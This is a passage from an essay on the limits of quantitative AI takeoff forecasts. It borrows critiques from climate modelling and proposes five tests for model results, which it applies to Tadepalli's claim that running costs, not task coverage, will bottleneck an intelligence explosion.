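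A model that fits the data may still be wrong, because different models can fit the same data and two errors in one model can cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater forecasts with what happened later. None of the forecasts was accurate, in some cases because the modellers had calibrated their models on records too short to show the range of possible conditions. Takeoff modellers have an even shorter record of the conditions they care about.

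Adding whatever the model lacks also adds parameters that someone has to estimate. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes this trade-off, known as O'Neill's conjecture: a model that is too simple makes systematic errors because it omits something important, while one that is too complex accumulates errors from all its estimated parameters. For example, if a forecast multiplies four independent quantities, each known to within a factor of 2, the result is good to within a factor of 4. With nine such quantities, it is good only to within a factor of 8.

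The number of possible interactions grows even faster. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) gives it as 2^k − k − 1 for k parameters, which is 247 for Kwa's 8-parameter model and about 8.6 billion for the 33-parameter AI Futures Model. Most of those interactions will be negligible, but nobody can check them all.

Extra detail can also hide the assumption that produces a result. After governments agreed in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, modellers extended integrated assessment models to reach that target. Puy and Saltelli point out that the extended models reached it by assuming that carbon-removal technologies, then at an early stage, would work on a global scale.

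*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying everything uncertain in a model at once, including the equations, and warns that this often reveals much more uncertainty than the modellers had reported. Simplifying a model doesn't remove that uncertainty. A takeoff model that omits experiment compute gives a narrower range of results only because its author has in effect assumed that experiments are never scarce. A modeller should add a component when there is evidence to set its parameters, and otherwise state the omission next to the result.

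### What a model can add

Pindyck objects to using climate models for numerical forecasts, but he thinks the early ones helped economists understand how emissions, warming and output affect one another. His own argument also depends partly on such models, because someone had to run several and compare them to learn that the discount rate matters more than the choice of model.

Takeoff models have produced findings of this kind too. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already shown that tasks AI can't do may hold back growth. Tadepalli's algebra adds that the AI workforce can grow too slowly for the tasks it takes over, and he considers this second way to fail the more interesting one. A forecaster who used a single number for the returns to research would have no reason to ask which of the two requirements was harder to meet. The 80% in the table takes a few minutes to calculate from the formula,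 but the formula itself came from the model.

Other findings came from comparing models or solving them under different conditions. Rebuilding the AI 2027 forecast showed how much its results depended on a diminishing return that the original had left out. The earlier example with r = 0.8 showed that progress can be very fast without a software intelligence explosion if compute keeps growing. These findings are conditional, so they can be right even if nobody knows how likely their conditions are to hold.

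Writing a model down also gives critics something definite to argue against. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares Davidson's project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. They expect events to depart substantially from the model and think its assumed equations could be completely wrong, but still value it as a baseline to criticise and compare with what happens.

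Defenders of climate models similarly argue that experts have models in their heads anyway, and that it is better to make these visible. Pindyck agrees that the inputs are expert opinion, but thinks experts should state their opinions directly and put them into a model simple enough for anyone to follow. In his example, experts give a 20% probability to a climate catastrophe that would cut output by 10%, a 10% probability to one that would cut it by 30%, and a 5% probability to one that would cut it by 50%. The expected loss is 7.5% of output, and readers can see which judgement to dispute.

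This approach works well for judging whether a takeoff accelerates, because that depends on a short formula. It works less well for judging how long a takeoff lasts if compute, staff and automation all change at once, because few people can follow several feedback loops in their heads.

### Five tests

The tests below are in order of how much work they usually take to start, and each uses the results of the earlier ones.

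1. Can a one-line formula reproduce the result? Find the condition that decides the output, take logarithms if it multiplies or divides inputs, and compare the centre and spread with the threshold. If the answer is within a few percentage points of the simulated one, cite the formula and its inputs as the evidence, and don't treat the number of draws as a reason for confidence. Some results fail to match, as Davidson and Houlden's four-month figures did when the initial speed-up was the only input used. In such cases the simulation is doing real work.

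2. Does the result survive a rival structure fitted to the same data? The rival has to match the evidence about as well as the original, since anyone can get a different answer from an equation that doesn't fit. Whitfill and Wu's substitution estimates of 2.58 and −0.10, from the same four companies, show how far apart two reasonable structures can be. If the result changes, report it separately for each structure. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement.

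3. Do any data rule out part of the input range? For each important input, name a value that was plausible before someone took a measurement and isn't now. If there is none, the range records opinions. It also helps to ask what could narrow the range soon. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing models, repeats the requirement that predictions can test a theory only if they are capable of refuting it. The reviewer of Davidson's model suggested running it from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, and picking out the earliest surprising predictions that anyone could check, perhaps for around 2027.

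4. Did the result surprise the modeller? A modeller who wanted a particular answer could have chosen inputs to get it, and surprise is some evidence against that. It is better evidence if the modeller wrote down the expected result before the first run. A surprise can also be a mistake in the code. Puy and Saltelli cite an estimate that commercial software has 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines, so the modeller should be able to explain the result in words before anyone relies on it.

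5. Would a sceptic's inputs reverse it? Let someone who doubts the result choose the inputs, within whatever limits the data set. The sceptic may be someone who expects *faster* progress. No draw from Kwa's ranges produces an explosion, for example, but raising his weight on labour from its maximum of 0.35 to 0.5 would produce one when automation is fastest and diminishing returns are weakest. If a result reverses, the dispute is about the inputs that reversed it, and more runs from the original ranges can't settle it.

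### Testing one claim

Tadepalli's 49% figure has already failed the first test. He is more confident in his claim that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, and that claim deserves the full set of tests.

A one-line formula does reproduce the 80% behind that claim. Growth in research input appears in both returns and cancels out, so efficiency is the bottleneck whenever

g_ν < k · s · g_h / (1−σ)

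At the baseline values, the left side, efficiency progress, is 0.92. The right side, how fast software improvements relax the limit set by tasks that only people can do, is 2.98. The 80% is therefore another restatement of the inputs, but the right side is more than three times the left.

Alternative model structures give mixed results. Tadepalli assumes that the amount of work in long tasks falls as a power of their length. If it falls exponentially instead, each doubling of the time horizon automates a larger share of the remaining work than the previous doubling did, which strengthens the claim. The data include only 15 tasks longer than four hours, so it is hard to tell which form fits better.

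But he also assumes that a long enough time horizon unlocks every research task. Suppose 10% of research time goes to work that AI systems can't do however long their horizons become. At his baseline elasticity, research output could then never exceed about 370 times what the human staff could produce alone. Capability would eventually be the bottleneck, though efficiency could still be the tighter limit for much of the growth before that point. Results on METR's tasks can't rule out such work, because those tasks have clearly defined goals and automatic scoring, and the work that stays with people may well have neither. Adding experiment compute to the model could also introduce a third bottleneck, more severe than either.

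Data narrow some inputs. METR's measurements put the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 at between 107 and 161 days. They narrow the tail index k much less, since its value depends heavily on the minimum task length Tadepalli counts. He based his range for the substitution elasticity between research tasks on assumptions in other models and the indirect evidence on compute and labour.

The paper doesn't record whether the result surprised him, but it goes against what one might expect from the economics of automation, which stresses the tasks machines can't do. The explanation is also easy to state: AI systems have been gaining new tasks faster than they have been getting cheaper to run.

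A sceptic can reverse the claim using values within the published ranges. If k is 0.52, the bottom of its range, and the other inputs are at baseline, capability becomes the bottleneck whenever the elasticity is below about 0.5. If k is at its baseline of 1.31, no elasticity in the range reverses the claim. The dispute is therefore about how much research work is in very long tasks and how well quick tasks can make up for slow ones.

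Without the 80%, the remaining claim is conditional. If experiments aren't scarce, longer time horizons eventually let AIs do nearly all research work, and that work isn't concentrated in very long tasks, then the cost of running AI researchers limits an explosion more than the range of tasks they can do. Anyone who accepts those conditions has a good reason to measure running costs first. Someone who doubts them could start by recording how long real AI research tasks take, including those that nobody can score automatically.
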